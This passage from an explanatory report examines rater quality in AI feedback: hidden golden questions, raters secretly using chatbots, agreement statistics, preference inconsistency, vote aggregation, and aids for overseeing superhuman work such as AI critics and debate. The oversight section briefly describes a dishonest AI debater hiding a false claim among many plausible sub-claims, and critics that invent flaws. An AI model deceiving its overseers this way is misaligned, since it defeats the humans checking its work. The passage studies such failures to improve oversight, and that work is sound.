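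Many airports similarly add fictional images of weapons and bombs to scans of real bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. The images measure how well screeners perform and give them feedback they would otherwise almost never get. They also make threats less rare, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Raters who look for dangerous outputs from a well-behaved model also seldom see any, so planted examples could help keep them alert as well as test them.

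### How many careful raters fail

Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters, 50 of whom guess every answer. Everyone judges 20 golden questions with two options each, and the pass mark is 16. Nearly all the guessers will fail. The number of careful raters who fail with them depends on how often careful people match the key:

| How often careful raters match the key | Careful raters who fail | Guessers who fail | Share of failures who were careful |
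|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 50 | 5% |
| 90% | 41 | 50 | 45% |
| 85% | 162 | 50 | 76% |

At 85%, a developer that dismissed everyone who failed would lose 162 good raters to remove 50 bad ones. A few wrong or debatable answers in the key are enough to cause this.

If the pass mark were lowered to 14, fewer careful raters would fail (21), and the test would still catch 47 guessers. Giving everyone who scores below 16 a second test, with another 40 questions and a pass mark of 28, works even better. Only about one careful rater would fail both tests, along with 49 of the guessers. The retest requires about 8,500 extra ratings, fewer than nine for each rater on the project.

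This calculation assumes that careful raters miss questions at random, but someone with unusual values won't. Suppose a rater reads everything but matches the key only 65% of the time, because the key labels crude jokes harmful and the rater disagrees. That person will fail the first test 88% of the time and both tests about 60% of the time. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the rater's removal more certain. The developer has to remove debatable questions from the test, and can find them by looking for those that otherwise reliable raters often miss.

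### Raters who use chatbots

Golden questions are much less useful for catching a rater who pastes the work into a chatbot. If the developer picked the questions because a reward model predicted the answers with high confidence, a good chatbot will probably get them right too.

Agreement scores may favor raters who have a chatbot do their work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, AI models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots to keep AI out of the crowd workers' answers. A worker who got past those barriers and used a chatbot would probably have had one of the highest agreement scores in the crowd.

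The practice is not new. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using them for open-ended questions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite both figures and add a survey of 155 researchers, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. The figure rose to 60% among researchers with more than five years of experience, so some of the others may simply have missed it. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

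The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64% of the researchers who had seen AI use. Neither is proof, since some people write blandly and experienced raters are quick. Automatic detectors are also unreliable, especially when a person has edited the text. Even so, 39% of these researchers had rejected submissions and 39% had blocked workers. As Velutharambath and colleagues point out, penalizing people on such weak evidence is an ethical problem, and it throws away valid data.

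A rater who only clicks A or B leaves no writing to examine. A developer could instead collect pairs on which people and popular chatbots usually disagree. Suppose it adds 30 pairs to a rater's work where 80% of supervised raters prefer the answer that the chatbots reject. An ordinary rater will side with the chatbots about 6 times, and someone who copies a chatbot will do so nearly every time. A rater who sides with them 25 times may just have unusual taste, so the next step is a short call in which the rater judges a few new pairs and explains each choice.

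The harm done by raters secretly using chatbots depends on what the ratings are for. If the question is whether a quotation appears in a source, a chatbot may help the rater find it. But if the developer wants to know what people find hurtful, it will be paying for a chatbot's answer that it believes is a person's. Raters who use the same few chatbots will also share those chatbots' mistakes.

The rules should therefore say which uses are allowed, with examples. A developer might allow translation and grammar correction but forbid asking a chatbot for the verdict. Raters should be able to disclose what they used without losing pay, because those who expect punishment will keep quiet. Warnings and blocked copying may discourage some people, but a determined rater can get around them. Respondents to the survey also suggested fair pay, interesting tasks and enough time to finish them. When a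 human opinion is essential, a smaller, supervised group may be worth the extra cost.

### Distress from harmful material

Someone has to read a model's worst outputs to label them. Even the short test by Liu and colleagues included requests about smuggling weapons and bullying a classmate, and full-time safety raters can see far worse every day.

A distressed rater may skip one topic, rush through it or start giving unusual verdicts on it, while doing normal work on everything else. A rater who has read hundreds of violent examples may also start to find such material milder. An overall accuracy score would not distinguish these changes from carelessness, so the developer should compare each rater's work across topics before drawing conclusions.

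Applicants should know what they will see before they accept the job. Once hired, they should be able to leave a topic without giving a reason or losing income, because raters who would lose a day's pay aren't really free to opt out. The developer can also limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material, blur images until the rater chooses to look, and pay for counseling that is kept confidential from managers. Each description of abuse planted as a golden question is one more that somebody has to read, so a developer should reuse ordinary items with settled answers where it can.

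### Warning, appeal and removal

A fair procedure has to remove people who aren't doing the work without also removing those who are tired, upset or in the minority. It could go as follows:

1. Before work starts, the developer tells raters that it uses hidden checks, what the pass mark is and what happens after a failure.
2. After a first failure, a person looks at when and where the mistakes occurred. If they come late in long sessions, the rater gets shorter ones. If they concern one distressing topic, the rater gets different work.
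3. If neither explains the mistakes, the rater receives a private warning that describes the kind of mistake, and then a longer retest with new questions. The rater continues to earn money in the meantime, but the developer keeps the new ratings out of training.
4. A rater who fails again sees the questions and explains the answers to a reviewer who didn't write the key and doesn't manage the rater. If the explanations show that the rater read the material and had a defensible view, the rater stays. The developer then corrects or drops the question and rescores everyone who failed because of it.
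5. If the rater can't explain the answers, the developer ends the contract, pays for the work already accepted and gives the reason in writing.

A rater found to have lied about holding a medical license doesn't need to be given a warning first, but must still be allowed to appeal, because licensing records contain errors and people change their names.

The developer must also decide what to do with a removed rater's past ratings. If the rater was accurate until March, there is no reason to delete February's ratings. If the rater falsely claimed to be a doctor, the developer should have a real doctor redo all of that rater's medical ratings. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers who filter out suspected AI answers to publish their criteria and compare the results with and without the excluded data. The same comparison is useful after any removal. If model A beats model B only after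 the developer drops 60 raters, outsiders need to know why the developer dropped them.

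## Measuring disagreement and combining the ratings

Raters will still disagree after a developer has removed the ones who weren't trying. Some misread an answer or understand the question differently. Others have no opinion or have different values. Developers usually summarize the disagreement in one agreement score and then merge the votes into one label. Both steps lose information, and how much that matters depends on why the raters disagreed.

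### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way, and it can be high just by chance. Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot answers, each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 84. Two people who each chose "safe" at random 90% of the time would agree on about 82, because both would say "safe" about 81 times and "unsafe" about once.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

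κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

The two raters flagged 18 answers as unsafe between them, but both flagged only 2 of them. For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of a psychiatric manual in which diagnoses of major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28.

High agreement and a modest kappa often go together when one label is rare. For *CompOrca* (2026), an AI judge checked the same training data five times for responses that didn't comply with the request. Any two passes agreed on about 98% of the responses, but kappa for the five passes was 0.68. Each pass flagged only about 3% of the data, and more than half of those responses went unflagged in at least one other pass.

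Cohen's kappa handles only two raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a variant called Fleiss' kappa for larger groups who all see the same items, and Krippendorff's alpha when each rater sees only some of them, as in most rating operations. Alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

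The two raters above disagree on 16% of answers. Two labels drawn at random from their combined 200 would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.16 / 0.181, or 0.12. Alpha can also count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5, as can weighted versions of kappa.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

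Suppose real differences between answers contribute a variance of 1, differences in raters' strictness contribute 0.5, and everything else contributes 0.5. The ICC for one rater is 1 / 2, or 0.5. Averaging three raters' scores divides the last two variances by three and raises the ICC to 0.75, which is why the three psychiatrists' average was more reliable than any one psychiatrist's ratings. Some versions of the ICC ignore strictness, because a harsh rater can still rank the answers correctly. In this example, such a version gives 0.67 for one rater, so a published ICC is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

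None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by how violent they were. The researchers pursued agreement so single-mindedly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Published rates for preference data

Two of the rates in the table below come from early OpenAI experiments, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Three come from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected scores for single answers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons of the same answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* extended the comparisons to more tasks and languages. *TaP* (2025) had people check preference data generated by AI models.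 *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat some of their comparisons three days later.

| Year | Source | Whose judgments agreed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers choosing the best of four texts | 60% |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers comparing two summaries | 73% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters comparing model outputs | 72.6% |
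| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowd workers | 63% |
| 2024 | *HelpSteer2* | Raters scoring helpfulness, before and after quality checks | Weighted κ 0.47, then 0.71 |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues | Raters comparing answers, before and after filtering | Weighted κ 0.49, then 0.88 |
| 2025 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Raters comparing answers, after filtering | Weighted κ 0.89 |
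| 2025 | *TaP* | People comparing 300 pairs of answers | Almost 80% |
| 2025 | Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals comparing work from their own occupation | 71% |
| 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later | 68% |

Ranking these projects by their agreement rates would be misleading, partly because chance agreement depends on the number of options. Raters who guess agree 25% of the time when picking one of four texts and 50% of the time when picking one of two. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, turns the 60% from 2019 into 0.47 and the 72.6% from 2022 into 0.45, so the two teams agreed about equally well.

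Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a summarization project in which agreement was about 65% on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from one model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a weaker model's summary and a human-written one. A developer can therefore raise its agreement rate by choosing easier pairs, but the paper argues that a model can learn only superficial things from such pairs.

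Filtering has an even larger effect. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair of answers, on a six-step scale from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". Weighted kappa was 0.49 for the raw ratings. It rose to 0.84 when they kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pairs where even those were far apart. Also dropping the pairs whose ratings averaged out to a tie raised it to 0.88. The filtered ratings may well be better training data, but the higher kappa doesn't show that they are. If five people chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement among people who never read the answers. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, but in the same direction.

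Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. For *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, expert raters marked whether a piece of work met specific factual, quantitative or structural requirements. They agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% expected by chance. The professionals hired by Patwardhan and colleagues judged which piece of work was better overall, and agreed 71% of the time.

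Finally, some studies compare a rater with an average instead of with another person. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 chatbot replies, with about five workers per reply. A worker's alpha with the average of the other workers was 0.32, while an AI judge's alpha with the workers' average was 0.58. The paper presents this as support for the AI judge. But a judge that makes fewer random errors than an individual will usually be closer to the average, even if the average is wrong.

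### When raters disagree with themselves

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the HealthBench doctors' verdicts into parts. Differences between doctors explained very little of it, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both doctors' settled views of particular cases and any day-to-day inconsistency. Researchers can separate these two only by asking the same doctor to judge the same case twice.

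In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If each choice has a one in five chance of departing from a person's usual preference, that person will repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two such people with identical tastes will also agree only 68% of the time, so that level of agreement between raters doesn't have to mean their tastes differ.

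Survey researchers have known about this problem since at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later showed that people also construct preferences on the spot, out of whatever the question brings to mind. These preferences are real at the time, but they can change with the wording of the question or the day it is asked.

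Ghafouri and colleagues looked for absent and constructed preferences in two public datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored 68,371 replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. For the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

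Ghafouri and colleagues counted a person as inconsistent if they scored two nearly identical items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (35.7%). A robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The true rate in PRISM is unclear because the larger pool may include different replies to the same message, which a consistent person could score differently.

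In 44 of the PRISM cases, the message, the reply and the model were all identical. On three occasions, one rater wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, to absent opinions. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one, a rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which a person could see as either balanced or evasive. Four looked like confusion or inattention. In one, a rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the rater's own message. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

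The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that such inconsistency happens but not how often. The classification is also partly circular. A case counted as an absent opinion mainly if the researchers couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about the reply, which helps explain why every greeting ended up in that group.

The way PRISM collected scores suggests another explanation. Raters scored up to four replies to their opening message on a slider without visible numbers, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 530 of the same people. A rater might give a plain greeting 100 beside three bad replies and 50 beside three warmer ones. This can't easily explain a score of 10, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

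Kirk and colleagues also found signs that people's preferences are stable. When shown what they had written two years earlier about how a chatbot should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though it is easy to agree with one's own words. The same people then talked to four models and scored and ranked them. Their scores and rankings put the same model first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People may have fairly stable views about chatbots in general but be unsure how to express them on a rating slider.

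### Wording, harshness and the labels that flipped

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at requests that meant nearly the same thing and judged three pairs to be equivalent. There were 281 cases of a person rating both requests in one of these pairs, and in 16.7% of them the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

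That person's ratings are hard to defend, but the 16.7% depends on three pairs that a single researcher characterized. The rate was 24.2% for the reactor pair, 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 5.0% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. In the software pair, one request includes the condition that nobody exploit the weaknesses and the other is for "detailed steps", so a careful rater could reasonably think the second is more dangerous.

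Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of requests. To measure consistency, they grouped the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance of an equal number of that rater's scores picked at random, and counted a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average.

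That percentage looks too high. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and labeled each request by which side of 50 most of their ratings fell on. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The published figure appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent raters flips about 11% of the labels. Some borderline labels would flip with any half of the raters.

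The measure itself may also favor people who condemn whole topics, which would help explain why its "consistent" raters were harsher. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at 11 levels of harm, so the requests within a theme should get different scores. But a rater who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will tend to look less consistent than one who gives every privacy question a 90.

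The raters' backgrounds barely predicted the ratio, whatever it measures. Ghafouri and colleagues tested race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and several psychological scores, and found no relationship that was statistically significant by the conventional standard. A developer therefore can't avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting a particular kind of person. In Li and colleagues' analysis, raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in the harm ratings themselves, while features of the request explained 27%.

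Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether training a model on the filtered ratings would improve it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth including, and leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't help. Inconsistency seems more useful as a warning that something is wrong with a question than as a reason to delete ratings automatically.

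### Finding out why raters disagree

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a blunt letter telling his sister that she isn't invited to his wedding, and the chatbot writes one. Of 100 raters, 55 call the letter harmful. The developer can investigate in four steps.

1. Look for mistakes. The developer asks for reasons and points raters to anything they overlooked. Ten of those who said "harmful" had missed that the user asked for a blunt letter, and they change their answer. The count is now 45 to 55.
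2. Ask again. The item comes back in another session, with at least 20 other items in between. Twenty raters switch, ten in each direction. They may have no opinion, or only a weak one, so the developer sets their votes aside. That leaves 35 to 45.
3. Find out what raters thought the question meant. Fifteen of the 45 took "harmful" to mean dangerous or illegal. The developer asks everyone a narrower question, whether the letter is crueler than the user's request required. These fifteen say yes and nobody else changes sides, so the count is 50 to 30.
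4. Treat what is left as a difference of values. The remaining 80 raters know the facts, understand the question in the same way and stand by their answers. Some of them think a chatbot should help people be as rude to their relatives as they like.

The majority verdict changed twice, although nobody's values changed. Real cases are messier, and a developer has the resources to do this only for a sample of the items on which raters disagree.

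For the first step, Kraus and Kroll distinguish three kinds of question. If anyone can observe the answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is error. Other questions are clearly defined but have ambiguous cases, such as what a blurry picture shows. For questions that draw on people's own beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist, they expect careful raters to disagree and advise against trying to remove the disagreement with a stricter definition. They recommend looking at the disagreements in a small pilot to see which kind of question the developer has.

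For the second step, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Even with 20 repeats, if a rater's true rate of self-consistency is 70%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points by chance, so the figures are more reliable for a group than for one person.

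When a rater changes their answer to a repeated question, the developer needs other evidence to tell why. If the rater also fails easy golden questions, carelessness is the likely cause. If the rater chooses "no opinion" when the form offers it, they probably had no opinion. If the rater answers exact repeats consistently but changes their answer when the developer rewords the question, the preference was probably constructed. A weak preference can still be worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has given the developer some information.

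Repeating an item won't reveal that a rater has misunderstood the question, as with the three readings of "helpful", and the same is true of AI judges. When a second model checked 2,000 responses that the *CompOrca* judge had called noncompliant in all five passes, it agreed on only 19.5% of them. Most of the disputed responses had explained that the input didn't support an answer, which the second model usually accepted as compliance.

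### Majority votes and weighted votes

When a question has a right answer, the usual way to combine ratings is to take the majority answer. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (all three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two 44.1%). If they are all wrong on the same items, the majority is also right 70% of the time.

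It is difficult to tell from real data which of these is happening. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right, independent rater errors would have produced 81% agreement, so the shortfall would suggest that the raters shared errors. But the researchers must have made mistakes too, because they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If their mistakes and the raters' were all independent, the majority would match the researchers about 78% of the time, close to the actual 77%. The raters may therefore have had few errors in common, apart from any that the researchers shared.

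Majority voting also gives good and bad raters equal weight. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The good rater chooses A and the others choose B. If A is correct, the chance of seeing these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The votes are four times as likely if A is correct, so if A and B were equally likely beforehand, A has an 80% chance of being right. Six of the weaker raters would all have to choose B to outweigh the good one. Over many items, the majority of these three raters is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the good rater alone.

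The developer usually doesn't know which raters are accurate. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to find out without an answer key. The method starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's accuracy from those labels, then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each type of item, because a rater might catch nearly every harmful answer but also flag many harmless ones.

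This may seem like getting something for nothing, but the information comes from who agrees with whom. Define a rater's edge as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that a guesser has an edge of 0. The good rater's edge is 0.8 and the others' is 0.2. If errors are independent, then for any two raters:

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = first rater's edge × second rater's edge

The good rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, so the product of their edges is 0.16 in each case. The two weaker raters agree with each other 52% of the time, so the product of theirs is 0.04. The good rater's edge is therefore the square root of 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The calculation assumes that most raters do better than guessing, and it needs pairs of raters to have rated many of the same items. *HelpSteer2* had about 1,000 raters, and any two rarely saw the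 same items, which would make it hard to estimate each person's accuracy this way.

Shared errors can make weaker raters look more accurate than a good one. Suppose the two weaker raters always pick the longer answer, which is right 60% of the time. They now always agree with each other, and each still agrees with the good rater 58% of the time. The same arithmetic gives them an estimated accuracy of 100% and the good rater 58%. A developer can protect against this by including golden questions and fixing their correct labels, so that the method judges raters partly by known answers.

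Dawid and Skene's method is therefore a good choice when a question has a right answer, raters differ in skill, and they make mistakes mostly independently of one another. When raters are about equally skilled, a majority vote does nearly as well and is easier to explain. Convenience alone doesn't justify using either method to decide a question of values on the public's behalf. Applied to the wedding letter, Dawid and Skene's method would treat the 30 people in the minority as inaccurate and might give their ratings less weight on later questions, including some where their views are common outside the company.

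### Keeping the spread of opinion

The alternative is to keep the disagreement in the data, most simply by storing every vote, so that a 50 to 30 split is recorded as a split and not just as the label "cruel". An ordinary reward model trained on all the votes will preserve some of the disagreement, because a close vote produces a small gap in reward. But a small gap can mean either that everyone finds the two answers about equally good or that two groups feel strongly in opposite directions.

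A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Suppose all the raters give one joke a 6 out of 10, while half of them give another joke a 10 and the rest give it a 2. Both jokes average 6. A developer that can see the range might decide to avoid any joke that a fifth of people find seriously hurtful, however much the others enjoy it.

A third option is to predict what each person wants. Li and colleagues found that models predicted harm ratings better when they adapted to the individual rater than when they predicted a consensus. But the practical benefit may be small. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained one model on each person's earlier ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. When people compared first replies from four models, they chose the personal one 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, and the original model without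 this training 22.0%. On a 100-point scale, the personal model scored only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one. Most of the improvement came from having varied raters rather than from keeping their preferences separate, though the study used a single, fairly small language model.

The developer can also ask which answers are acceptable instead of which is best. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, recruited 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 questions about life in their country. Three people judged each question and could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. Naming one winner per question would have discarded the other acceptable answers. It would also have made the answers in the first position look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14, although a majority had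 accepted a similar number in each position (79, 80 and 73).

Chua and colleagues suggest that the discarded answers reflect different cultural and historical perspectives. The raters' written reasons offer some support for this, but the 79% figure doesn't, because random choices could have produced a similar result. People accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more would have won a majority on about 80% of the questions. The result does show that many questions had no clear winner, so a reward model trained to prefer one answer would often learn from an arbitrary choice.

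All these methods make sense for disagreements that remain after the four steps, particularly if the raters are there to represent the public. They are a bad way to deal with mistakes. If 30% of raters believe that cold water kills yeast, a chatbot shouldn't say so 30% of the time. The methods also don't help when raters have no opinion, because they only preserve random answers.

Keeping the spread of ratings also postpones a decision, because the chatbot eventually has to answer someone. Sometimes one answer can satisfy everybody. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Some people say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A good answer can give both dates and explain the difference. The wedding letter is harder, because the chatbot either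 writes the cruel version or doesn't. It could offer a gentler draft first and write the harsh one if the user insists, but the developer, or whoever has the authority, still has to choose that policy.

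## Helping raters judge work beyond their ability

Suppose a town asks a chatbot whether to replace its water pipes and gets 30 pages of survey data, leak forecasts and cost estimates. A careful, well-paid rater with no engineering background could spend an afternoon on the report and still not know whether its conclusion follows. Higher pay won't help, just as bonuses didn't help workers transcribe speech they couldn't make out. An engineer would do better but might need a week, and the developer may have ten thousand such reports to rate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that AI systems now exceed human abilities in so many fields that the people giving feedback can no longer tell whether outputs are correct, helpful or safe.

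The usual response is to give raters help, mostly from other AI systems.

| Aid | What the rater receives | What the rater still has to judge | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Many small questions | Each piece | Mistakes in how the pieces fit together |
| AI criticism | A list of alleged flaws | Whether each objection is right | Missed flaws and invented ones |
| Debate | A case for each of two answers | Which case is better | The more persuasive side wins |
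| Suggested labels | A verdict | Whether to accept it | Copying |

### Splitting the task

A rater can check a leak forecast on page 12 of a document without understanding a loan on page 20. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the extreme case of this idea, in which an argument branches into smaller and smaller claims and people answer only the questions at the ends of the branches.

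Small error rates add up, however. If the report has 40 steps and a rater judges each one correctly 98% of the time, the rater will get all 40 right only 45% of the time. Having three such raters vote on each step would raise that to 95%, if their mistakes are independent.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a second problem, in AI safety research, that more raters won't help with. Suppose three forecasts in the report predict that the pipes will fail within ten years because they all use the same faulty survey. The calculations are correct, so raters who check the forecasts one at a time will approve each one, and the town will count them as three independent reasons to dig up its streets. According to the paper, existing methods of splitting up hard tasks have no good way to combine evidence that is related like this.

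In recursive debate, two AI systems break a problem into simpler parts and argue about those. A dishonest system could exploit this by breaking a false claim into so many plausible parts that its opponent can't find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol designed to make this strategy fail.

### Criticism from an AI

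An AI critic reads an output and lists possible errors. This helps raters because checking an objection is often much easier than thinking of it. A rater might never notice that a report divides a cost by the wrong number of households, but could confirm the mistake in a minute once a critic points to the line.

Critics may also correct the most common kind of mistake, accepting a wrong answer, by giving the judge reasons to reject it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had weaker AI models judge the answers of stronger ones. In 14 of the 20 conditions it reviewed, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one.

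Sometimes those reasons are false. Invented objections were rare on ARC, a reasoning benchmark (0.8% to 1.7%), but more common on programming problems (3.0% to 10.7%). The harm from invented objections depends on how many outputs are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs work, and a critic finds the real fault in 70 of the 100 broken ones but invents a fault in 90 of the working ones. A rater who believes every objection will reject 160 programs, more than half of which work.

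In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal summarize the same research. They found that having a critic and the answer's author debate worked better than simpler methods when the judge was above a certain level of ability. All the judges were AI models, so this work doesn't show whether an ordinary rater would be above that level.

### Debate with human judges

Debate rests on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In the first experiments with people, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate on hard reading comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did find a benefit. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read, while two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could show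 the judge short quotations verified by the software. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 played the debaters and the adviser, accuracy didn't differ between the two formats. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also used stories the judges couldn't read, with AI debaters, and found that human judges outperformed AI judges in every format tested.

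The judges in those experiments had no prior opinion, because the stories were fictional. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate could change the minds of people who were already mistaken.

The researchers chose ten scientific topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether people had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chose between two narrower claims, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the participant chose between the same two claims again.

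In each experiment, the researchers made sure that about half the participants began with the false general belief, discarding some responses at random if necessary. This balance let them count both how many people who began wrong were corrected by a debate and how many who began right were misled.

The five experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Of those 92, 38 (41.3%) were right about the specific claim before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Another group of 80 questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true claim or the false one.

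| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Single adviser | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

The single adviser changed many minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it left people more confident than the debate did. Ordinary RLHF is a milder version of this setup, because the rater sees only the model's argument for its own answer.

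The changes of mind are better evidence for debate than the final accuracy is. If 92 people guessed at random, 53 could easily be right, and the gap of 9 percentage points between the two groups' final scores could also be chance. People who started with the false general belief went from 20% right to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. In another experiment, participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is uncertain whether the benefit carries over to related questions.

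The highest accuracy came from combining judges. Carro and colleagues used answers they had already collected to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. Simple majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by reported confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right for 47 groups and the simple majority for 45, so the advantage of weighting may be luck. Individuals in the experiments that supplied these votes were right about 59% of the time after the debate, and three independent judges of that quality would reach 63% by simple majority.

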